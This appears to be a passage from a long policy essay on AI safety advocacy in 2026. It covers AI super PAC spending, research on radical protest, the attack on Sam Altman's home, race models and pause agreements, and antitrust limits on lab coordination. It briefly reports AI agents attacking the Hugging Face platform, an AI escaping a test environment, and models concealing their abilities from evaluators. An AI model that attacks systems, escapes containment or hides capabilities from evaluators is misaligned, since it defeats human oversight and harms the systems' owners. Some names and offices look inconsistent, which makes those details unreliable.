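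By autumn, the two largest AI networks had become cautious. They put $50.7 million into the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future's allies made their biggest bet on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, spending more than $4 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

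Leading the Future's high win rate is a poor guide to its power, because a group can inflate its record by backing candidates who are already likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. An earlier article, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), reported that AI and cryptocurrency groups together had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. Most of the money in those races came from cryptocurrency companies, so the results are better evidence about that industry than about AI.

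Even candidates who win may disappoint the donors who backed them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. NDTV Profit reported that Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not give again.

Election results don't show how many legislators decided not to write a bill. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, believes Leading the Future meant to intimidate lawmakers. She says in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* that the group wanted them to avoid "sticking their necks out on AI safety". Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects lawmakers to fear voters more than the group's money. He may be right about the public mood,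 but companies that want no law have the easier task because they only have to stop a bill once.

Campaigns for regulation almost certainly helped create Leading the Future. It started soon after the Senate rejected the ban on state laws, and its main target was a legislator who had written one. However, the cryptocurrency industry built an even better-funded political operation, though nobody had accused it of endangering humanity. An industry that expects costly regulation will fight it whatever the reasons for it, and safety advocates could have avoided the fight only by asking for nothing that AI companies would mind. They do have some choice about timing. A legislator who sponsors a strict bill before there are voters or donors to defend it takes a much greater risk than one who waits until there are, and a public defeat may discourage the next sponsor.

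### Extreme protest and its effect on moderates

A protest that blocks a road or damages property gets more attention than a march. Some people who see it will think the protesters behaved immorally and feel they have little in common with them. They may then turn against the cause, or against moderate groups that had nothing to do with the protest. But the moderates may instead look more reasonable by comparison and gain support. Sociologists call either outcome a radical flank effect.

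*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total, on how people react to protesters. The protests concerned causes such as animal rights, abortion and opposition to Trump, and the extreme versions included blocking highways and vandalising property. Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. Participants' own politics made little difference. Liberals, for example, thought less of anti-Trump protesters who had stopped carloads of Trump's supporters from reaching a rally. Feinberg told Dolan (2020), in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*, that extreme protests against Trump even made people more willing to support him.

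Activists seem not to expect extreme action to reduce popular support. In a pilot study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the same researchers questioned 121 activists. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they generally believed that it would increase support.

Two of the three researchers then studied the effect on moderates with another sociologist. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports one experiment on animal rights with 1,116 Americans and another on climate change with 1,656. Participants read about one group and then about a moderate group, whose description was always the same. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and aims independently. In the versions with radical tactics, the animal rights activists blocked traffic, threw blood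 and entrails over streets and meat lorries, and sometimes advocated violence, while the climate activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. In the other versions, the first group held peaceful marches and teach-ins.

The moderate group did slightly better when the first group had been radical:

| Average rating of the moderate group | After reading about radical tactics | After reading about moderate tactics |
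|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.25 | 5.01 |
| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 73.2 | 69.3 |
| Identification with the group, climate (100-point scale) | 59.0 | 53.8 |
| Willingness to act for the group, climate (100-point scale) | 53.1 | 48.9 |

Both differences in support are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual answers vary. The radical tactics also reduced support for the group that used them by far more than they raised support for the moderates. In the animal rights experiment, support for that group was 2.99 with radical tactics and 3.94 with peaceful ones, a difference four times as large as the moderates' gain. Radical aims had no consistent effect on the moderates.

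The two sets of experiments disagree less than their titles suggest. Feinberg and colleagues measured opinions of the extreme protesters, whereas Simpson and colleagues measured opinions of others in the same movement. An extreme protest can make people think less of the protesters and more of those others. The experiments do differ on support for the cause itself, which fell in Feinberg's but not in Simpson's. Perhaps reading about a respectable group afterwards reassured Simpson's participants that the cause had sensible supporters. Results were more favourable still in the climate protest experiments that Anthropocene Magazine (2025) describes, where extreme protests reduced support for the protesters but made people more concerned about climate change than moderate protests did.

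Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. In Britain, support for the environmental charity Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9% in surveys taken before and after a more radical group, Just Stop Oil, obstructed the M25 motorway. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to support the charity. But there was no similar population that missed the protests to compare them with, so other causes are hard to rule out.

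These results need care when applied to AI. Simpson and colleagues recruited Americans online, told them about invented groups, and immediately asked for their opinions. The researchers point out that reading about two groups one after the other makes the contrast unusually clear. They also expect the effect to shrink, and perhaps reverse, if opponents persuade the public that radicals and moderates are the same people. Opponents of AI regulation could attempt this quite easily, because most people have never heard of the separate safety groups, several of these groups share donors, and Stop AI's founders came out of PauseAI. The finding about aims is more encouraging for campaigners, since it suggests that a group demanding a complete halt to AI does its moderate allies little harm as long as it behaves peacefully.

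### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He reportedly carried a document with the names and addresses of other AI executives, had written online about the risk of extinction from AI, and had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

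With this statement and its ban on illegal protest, PauseAI had done most of what a moderate group can do to distance itself from the crime. But anyone can join a public chat server, and an opponent can use that link alone to connect the group with the crime. PauseAI also cannot drop the belief it shares with the suspect, that AI may kill everyone, because that belief is the reason the group exists.

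It is unclear whether warnings of extinction make such attacks more likely. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) calls the violence an expected consequence of safety advocates' warnings, especially the more inflammatory ones, though it does not blame the advocates. Transformer's article points out that climate campaigners have described a threat to human survival for decades without provoking many attacks on oil executives, and suggests that a political movement gives angry people something better to do. A single attack cannot settle the question, since nobody knows how many people have been dissuaded from violence by peaceful campaigning.

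Safety advocates were not the only source of anger. Two other people arrested for shooting at Altman's house within days of the first attack reportedly had no connection with the first suspect. In Indiana that month, a councillor who had approved a data centre found 13 bullet holes and a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Many people on Instagram and Reddit cheered the attack on Altman, while most people in AI safety condemned it. The online comments don't represent the public, but they suggest that violence doesn't always turn people against a cause. Candidates who favour regulation did well seven months later, so the attack evidently did not ruin the cause, though the cause may have lost some support that nobody measured.

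Campaigners have the most control over their own language. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a video producer, to lead its public engagement. Transformer reports that it parted ways with him just over two weeks later because of podcast clips in which he had called burning down the labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the wording. The experiments on radical flanks suggest that an open separation like this one should help a moderate group.

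### Whether to build a mass movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht combined several of these worries into a case against any popular movement for AI safety. He argues that few people will march because of a complicated argument about losing control of AI, so organisers will have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies, and unite them behind something simple. But useful safety policy changes as the technology does. If a movement had been built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, its demand would have been unworkable by 2025, and its members might have treated any change of course as betrayal.

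Leicht expects an AI movement to drift towards popular causes that have little to do with safety, because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk. A road safety campaign, by contrast, can move from seat belts to speed limits because everybody can count the deaths.

Leicht also fears that organisers would devalue existing support. Senators rejected the ban on state AI laws because they believed the opposition was spontaneous. A legislator who hears from 5,000 worried voters assumes that many more feel the same way, but not if a wealthy donor paid to organise them. Opponents already make this charge. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, on a strongly partisan website, accuses staff of the Center for AI Safety of hiding their employer while they built a supposedly grassroots movement on the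 right. Such accusations can do damage even if they are unfair. Leicht would prefer separate groups with their own narrow causes, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child abuse images.

Supporters of public campaigning think private persuasion has already failed. PauseAI says that a member of the European Parliament agreed with its arguments but could not act on them without public support. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that organised groups will shape the result. If safety advocates stay out, their concerns will be left out too. Extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll, so advocates may need allies with more popular causes to get it addressed in law at all. Sherman makes a similar point about Ohio families who worry about a data centre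 near the school or what their teenager is doing on ChatGPT. But these groups may not be able to agree. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of data centres and researchers who write about superintelligence.

Events since then have supported Leicht's prediction of drift. Politicians now attach AI to policies they already wanted. Bernie Sanders, an example given by jasmi.news, cites AI as a reason for public health insurance and a tax on billionaires. However, this happened without a large movement for AI safety. Public anger grew mainly out of concerns about data centres and jobs, and safety advocates could not have prevented it by choosing not to campaign. Leicht's argument is therefore strongest against donors who secretly manufacture a movement, and much weaker against advocates who openly join an existing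 one. It is also much harder to call the movement fake once candidates have won elections by promising to restrain AI companies.

### False alarms

Experts who warn of a danger can lose credibility if it does not arrive. People hear that disaster is close, and when some years pass without one, they conclude that the experts were wrong. They may then ignore a later warning that is right.

How much credibility an expert loses when a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen depends on the probability they gave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener is split 50-50 between believing that the expert understands AI and believing that there is no danger at all. If the expert gives a 90% chance of catastrophe within five years and none happens, the listener's confidence in the expert should fall from 50% to about 9%. If the expert had given a 10% chance, it should fall only to about 47%. However,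 journalists are more likely to put the word "extinction" in a headline than the probability the expert gave.

Some people who feared AI raised this problem in 2023, soon after the open letters and the statement on extinction. One researcher, who thought dangerous AI was most likely more than ten years away, imagined looking back on the excitement from 2028. AI would have brought benefits and some ordinary harms, but nothing close to extinction. The politicians who had taken the warnings seriously would be embarrassed, as people had been by *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that warned of economic collapse, and the real danger might be just beginning. The researcher wanted people to keep giving warnings but to say plainly that nobody knew when the danger would come. They should also stay on good terms with those who study AI's present harms, the researcher argued, since those people might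 look right in five years.

Others replied that AI would keep producing impressive and worrying results even if the worst was decades away, so few people would see the warnings as false alarms. The counterargument was that impressive results might make AI look harmless. If people used it every day and benefited, they would have little patience with anyone who wanted to slow it down.

So far the reply has been more accurate than the warning. AI has advanced very quickly since 2023, and voters trust it less as they use it more. In the victory speech after his decisive re-election in November 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia talked about technology leaders who build bunkers while warning that AI "risks human extinction". A politician would not choose that line if the subject had become an embarrassment. Governments did lose interest in 2025, sooner than the researcher had feared, but Whittlestone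 does not list disappointment over a failed prediction among the reasons. Still, 2028 is more than a year away, and the same risk returns whenever an advocate gives a confident date. Advocates face much less of this risk if they say that AI could cause a catastrophe soon and explain how unsure they are.

A related complaint is that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI already does. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. People read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

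This is good evidence that members of the public can hold both worries at once. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time, or donors, who have fixed budgets. The writer of jasmi.news recalls mentioning an interest in jobs to safety advocates in early 2025, and one replied, "I don't worry much about short-term harms." A remark like that could lose the movement an ally even if the movement's headlines don't distract anyone.

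### What opposition proves

Successful campaigns create opponents too, so opposition does not prove that a campaign has backfired. Leading the Future would have had no reason to spend millions against a legislator whose law did not matter, and the White House would not have bothered with Fiefia's bill if it had expected the bill to fail. A campaign that makes no enemies may be too weak for anyone to notice. However, campaigners can easily abuse this reasoning by counting every attack as a success.

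Knowing who the opponents are and what they would have done without the campaign helps show whether it lost allies. A venture capitalist who always disliked regulation and now pays to fight it is a more active opponent, but not a lost ally. A legislator who was ready to sponsor a bill and changed their mind because of a protest is a lost ally. The Republicans who turned away from AI safety after Biden's order might be lost allies too, although many of them were willing to defend state AI laws a few months later.

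Researchers could investigate this more directly than they have by counting the Republican sponsors of similar AI bills before and after the executive order, or by asking legislators and their staff in confidence why they abandoned a bill. If many said a donor had threatened them, donors' spending would be more damaging than the election results suggest. If they cited campaigners' conduct, that would be much better evidence of backfire than a hostile advertisement.

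## How agreements to slow down can raise the risk

A lab that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, and the most capable AI may then come from a less careful company. If every lab slows down together, they all gain time for safety work without falling behind one another. Lab leaders can therefore sincerely want a slower pace and still keep racing. In July 2026 senior employees of several labs signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). An agreement would let each company slow down only if the others did too.

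*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes one such scheme, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, and the other developers stop work on similar models. Researchers then study the danger and add precautions, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

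An agreement to slow down could leave the world in more danger than a race would. Careless developers could stay out, or a member could cheat. Computing power could build up during a pause and then produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities. A few companies or one state could gain too much power, and a weak agreement could take the place of a stronger one. But racing is also dangerous, and a simple model helps explain why.

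### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety effort from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety effort, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety effort is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

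Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. A team that cuts its safety effort from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by about half a percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs a 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by half a point. It gains nothing overall, so both teams choose complete safety and there is no disaster.

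Now suppose both teams know that one has a capability of 1.5 and the other 1.2. If the stronger team chose complete safety, its score would be 0.5, and the weaker team could beat it by cutting its own safety effort to just under 0.7. The stronger team therefore cuts its effort to 0.3, the highest level at which the weaker team can't beat it. The weaker team could then tie only by abandoning all precautions, which would make disaster certain if it won, and such a win is worth nothing to it. The stronger team wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

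The table gives the average risk over all possible capabilities, calculated from the model's formulas, where *n* is the number of teams, *x* is the winner's capability, and Δ is the winner's lead over the second-place team. Calculated safety efforts above 1 count as 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety effort | Risk with two teams, *e* = 1 | Risk with two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Risk with five teams, *e* = 1 |
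|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | µ/(*en*) | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | Δ/*e* | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk here because teams that know the race is close also know that a small cut in safety could decide it. The risk falls when teams are less hostile to each other and usually rises when there are more of them. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour building trust between teams and merging them, and suggest that teams could also agree to take more care than they would at equilibrium.

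Several of the model's assumptions don't hold for real labs. AI development has no single finish line, so labs can learn from accidents that fall short of catastrophe. In the model, cutting safety always makes a team faster, but carelessness can also slow a lab down. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. An enmity of 1 is also extreme, since few executives would consider a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe that might kill them. The model's percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the incentive behind them is real.

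The conditions in the safest row of the table probably no longer hold. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought teams were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs now publish test scores when they release a model, and rivals can try it the same day.

The labs still know less about each other's unreleased models, and the race model implies that they have a reason to keep it that way. It implies no reason to hide accidents, testing methods or ways of fixing a fault, because the teams in it learn only about capability. A lab that explains how its AI escaped from a test environment may help every other lab without revealing how soon it expects to win.

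An agreement to slow down makes this separation harder, because members have to check on one another and the checks reveal progress. An outside evaluator could limit what members learn by telling them only whether a model passed. But a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities is probably very capable, so even that result could frighten rivals into hurrying. Complete secrecy isn't a solution either, because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, it makes trust harder to build.

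### When only careful developers slow down

A voluntary agreement appeals most to companies that already worry about safety. No leader of Meta signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, even though it committed its signatories to nothing. More companies would probably stay out of an agreement that cost them money.

Suppose a careful lab is six months ahead of a careless one and pauses for a year. If the careless lab continues at its usual pace, it finishes the year six months ahead. Its lead may then grow, because a better model attracts investment and can help build the next one. The careful lab has gained a year for safety research, but the research may do little good if the lab now in front ignores it.

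A pause can do harm even if the careful lab stays ahead, because it can shrink the lab's lead. In the model, when all capabilities are known and enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead can maintain a safety effort of 0.8 and runs a 20% risk of disaster. If an agreement binds only the leader and the gap shrinks to 0.3, the risk rises to 70%. A lead is useful for safety partly because it lets the leader slow down later, when its models are more dangerous, and an early pause uses up some of that lead.

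This argument is much weaker when the outsiders are far behind. A one-year pause by labs with a three-year lead leaves them two years ahead, and outsiders who mostly copy the leaders will have less to copy. So judging an agreement requires knowing who would stay out and how quickly they could catch up.

The obvious remedy is to include every serious competitor. Labs could promise to slow down only once all of them had joined, or a government could impose the same rule on every lab. A conditional promise lets a single company block the agreement or demand special terms for joining. A national law avoids that problem but doesn't bind foreign developers. A treaty could bind them, but it would take longer to negotiate and might contain only what its least willing member accepted. A group of leading labs could instead agree to a pause shorter than their lead over other developers, though they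 would have to estimate that lead correctly.

### Secret cheating

A developer that signs an agreement and secretly breaks it is more dangerous than one that refuses to sign, because the others slow down believing that it has too. The best-known example comes from biological weapons. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 it signed a convention with the Soviet Union, Britain and many other countries that banned developing or possessing such weapons. The Soviet Union secretly continued its own programme after signing.

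The Soviet Union then expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

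The convention did not provide for routine inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments had suspicions about Sverdlovsk but learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

It is less clear that the convention made the world more dangerous. The Soviet programme was older than the treaty, and the Americans had already given up theirs. They also kept nuclear weapons, which could deter a germ attack. The lack of inspections also meant that countries that complied couldn't prove it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too.

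Cheating on an AI agreement could do more damage than cheating on a ban on biological weapons. If a secret project produced a decisive lead, the other members might have no way to deter the cheat, and if its AI escaped human control, they would suffer too. But the largest AI projects are harder to hide than biological weapons programmes. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, whereas training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could look for large data centres and compare what they find with records of chip sales.

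Better software, which lets a developer do more with the same chips, would be much harder to detect. People inside the company could help. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside labs with roughly an employee's access, and Holland & Knight note that American bank supervisors already work this way. Legal protection for whistleblowers would also help, since it was a defector who exposed Biopreparat. But an evaluator may never hear of a project in another building, and a government is unlikely to give foreigners such access to its military laboratories. Verification only has to catch serious violations before the cheat has gained too much from them.

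### A jump after the pause

Chip factories may keep running while labs pause, so the first model trained after the pause could use far more computing power than any before it. In a hypothetical example, the computing power available for the largest training run triples every year, and an agreement stops large runs for two years. When the agreement ends, a lab can train a model with nine times as much computing power as the last. Without the pause, the lab would probably have trained an intermediate model with three times as much, and researchers could have found that model's faults before anyone built the next. People who work on AI safety call the unused capacity a compute overhang.

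When a pause ends, several labs might also sharply increase their computing power in the same month, since each would know that the others were about to. Researchers would have kept finding better training methods during the pause, so capability could increase more than it would from the added computing power alone.

This objection is weaker than it first seems. After two years, the lab in the example is no further ahead than it would have been without an agreement, so the pause has still gained time. The intermediate model is lost, but that outweighs the extra time only if researchers would have learned more from studying that model than they learned from two more years with the older ones. A company barred from training large models also has less reason to buy chips, although it will still want some to serve its existing customers. There is little direct evidence either way, because the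 six-month pause that campaigners requested in 2023 never happened.

An agreement could avoid most of the jump that follows the end of a ban by setting a slowly rising limit on training runs instead. This is one attraction of pacing, but somebody would have to decide each year how far to raise the limit. Members could also limit purchases of new chips, but hospitals, scientists and ordinary businesses use the same chips. A ban with a fixed end date makes the jump worse, because every lab can stock up on chips and prepare for the same day.

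### Power in a few hands

An agreement among the leading labs could protect them from new competitors. *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when, and whether, a rival's model reaches the market. A $50 million test might be a small expense for Google but more than a start-up could pay. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in September 2026 that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

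The race model leaves out the danger of concentrated power. In the model, having fewer teams is usually safer, and a single team would have no reason to cut corners. But a company with the only advanced AI in the world would have extraordinary power even if the AI did exactly what it was told. A government that can inspect every lab and stop any training run could also order the labs to work for it. An agreement that kept one country permanently ahead would give that country's government power over everyone else.

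Several safeguards could make such abuse harder. Members could publish their thresholds, admit any company that meets them, and leave the testing to evaluators they don't pay. A time limit would protect competition by forcing members to justify the agreement again. But evaluators need technical knowledge that few people outside the labs have, so many of them will be former or future employees. And, as discussed above, a time limit can also encourage a rush when the agreement expires.

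### How antitrust law treats a slowdown

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output usually fall in this group. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, and that its choice between the two standards would probably decide the case.

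Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust law. In the 1970s a professional society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low prices would make engineering unsafe. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) quotes the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling, which rejected this argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the antitrust laws.

The legal risk depends heavily on how labs arrange a pause. Felstead applies the law to four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme:

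| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Labs sign a contract with one another to pause | Considerable, because a court may find it illegal per se |
| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, and all pause when one lab's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests improve the case for the rule of reason |
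| A law requires all of them to pause | None from obeying the law |

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these rules, but states and private citizens can sue too. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly supported Amodei's call for pacing. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but say competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They will need to show that there was an agreement, and courts have generally refused to infer one just because rivals behaved alike. But even a weak case can discourage a company's lawyers from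 approving the next meeting with competitors.

Companies that cooperate on safety already have some protection from antitrust liability. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and partners who notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks the act would cover labs that design tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. It probably wouldn't cover a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product.

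The agencies also stated in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cybersecurity threats were unlikely to cause antitrust problems, and Congress exempted such exchanges the next year. These are useful precedents for labs that want to warn one another about a model's weaknesses, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that they don't settle whether competitors may discuss release dates or the pace of development.

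A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains how the department would respond to a particular plan. General guidance is scarcer because the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They began consulting on new ones in February 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*. The old guidelines would have given frontier labs little reassurance, because they offered a safe zone only to partners with no more than 20% of a market, or to research projects with at least three independent rivals. Guidance also doesn't prevent private lawsuits, although a judge may find it persuasive.

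### The argument over an exemption

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. The argument for a waiver is that labs may avoid useful cooperation for fear of a lawsuit, even one they would probably win. Earlier in 2026, senators had tried to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, as Gold reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

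Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, replied that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption seemed to be "moat-digging", meaning keeping competitors out. An antitrust expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) added that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. An exemption would also be hard to police, because the companies know far more than any regulator about which delays their safety requires.

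Others think the labs can discuss safety without special permission. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said his company had been doing so with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not forbid legitimate cooperation on safety, and Stanley Woodward, who runs it now, offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes arranging the talks without one. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's contributors rejected a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to publish guidance.

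Much of this disagreement comes from treating information sharing and agreements to slow down as the same activity. Labs can probably share test results and warnings under existing law, and guidance would reassure them with little harm to competition. But agreeing on a slower pace poses a real legal problem, which Kanter's assurance about legitimate safety work doesn't solve.

A law requiring every lab to slow down would be better than a waiver allowing labs to agree to do so, because it would bind careless companies as well as careful ones and elected officials would set the terms. But Congress may not pass one in time. Felstead suggests amending the 1993 act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, under a transparent process with a time limit and outside review. This would protect much less conduct than a general exemption, although companies could still exaggerate a danger to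 delay a rival or keep asking for extensions.

### Weak agreements in place of strong ones

After passing an AI law, a government may believe it has dealt with AI. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* argues for this reason against campaigning for rules that are not explicitly aimed at preventing extinction. Campaigners might persuade officials to act against "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards, or against models that help to make biological weapons. The labs might spend heavily to solve those problems, then keep building more capable systems with the government's approval until one escapes human control.

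To prevent this, the campaigners would have to return to the same officials and explain that they had known about a greater danger all along. The officials might feel deceived. They would also have promised voters and companies the benefits of AI once the original problems were solved, and would now have to break that promise. The essay recommends explaining the risk of extinction from the beginning. Its author has since changed some of these views and says the essay no longer fully represents them.

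The argument assumes that a short delay is worth very little because nobody will learn how to control advanced AI in a few extra years. If safety researchers can use the time, a law aimed at another problem may still help by slowing development. One reader illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will become dangerous gradually, and that modest regulation would have a 50% chance of preventing disaster in that case but no chance if the change were sudden. Modest regulation would then have a 40% chance of success overall, making it a far better bet than a demand for much stricter rules that has a 5% chance of working in either case. The conclusion would change if sudden danger were much more likely, or if winning modest rules made strict ones impossible.

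Some weak first agreements are later strengthened, and others are not. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system. Negotiators spent years drafting one, but the United States rejected it in 2001. The agreements on the ozone layer did grow stronger. A 1985 convention set no limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to cut the main ones by half, and in 1990 its members agreed to phase them out entirely. It helped that scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer and that chemical companies were developing substitutes they could sell. There is no agreed measure of the danger from AI, and no one can sell a substitute for the most capable model, so a first agreement on AI is less likely to grow stronger by itself.

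Campaigners can improve the chances by pushing for a law that lists preventing loss of control among its purposes and specifies what would trigger stricter rules, such as a model concealing its abilities from evaluators. They can also ask for a compulsory review every year or two. Reviews would let lawmakers update the rules as the technology changes, but they would also give opponents a chance to weaken the law, and by then those opponents may have more money to spend on doing so.

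## A test case: the calls to slow AI development in September 2026

In one week of September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, the leaders of four major labs said development should slow down, and the governments of the United States and China rejected the idea. The episode tests the three dangers described so far: that warnings speed up the race, that campaigning creates more opponents than supporters, and that attempts at agreement do more harm than good. The test is imperfect because AI agents had attacked a real company two months earlier, which would have changed some minds even if nobody had called for a slowdown.

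### From the July attack to the pacing essay

Some people inside the labs already wanted more restraint. In June Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked for binding rules, including outside tests of the most capable models and a government agency that could block dangerous ones, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In July a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Other labs, including Anthropic, had similar but less serious incidents. Late that month, employees of several labs published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). More than 1,000 lab employees endorsed the idea.

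The public took longer to notice. Jasmine Sun, who writes jasmi.news, recalled in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that people had heard of the Hugging Face attack by mid-August but were much more upset about data centres. On 26 August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, published an investigation, and the attack began to look much worse.

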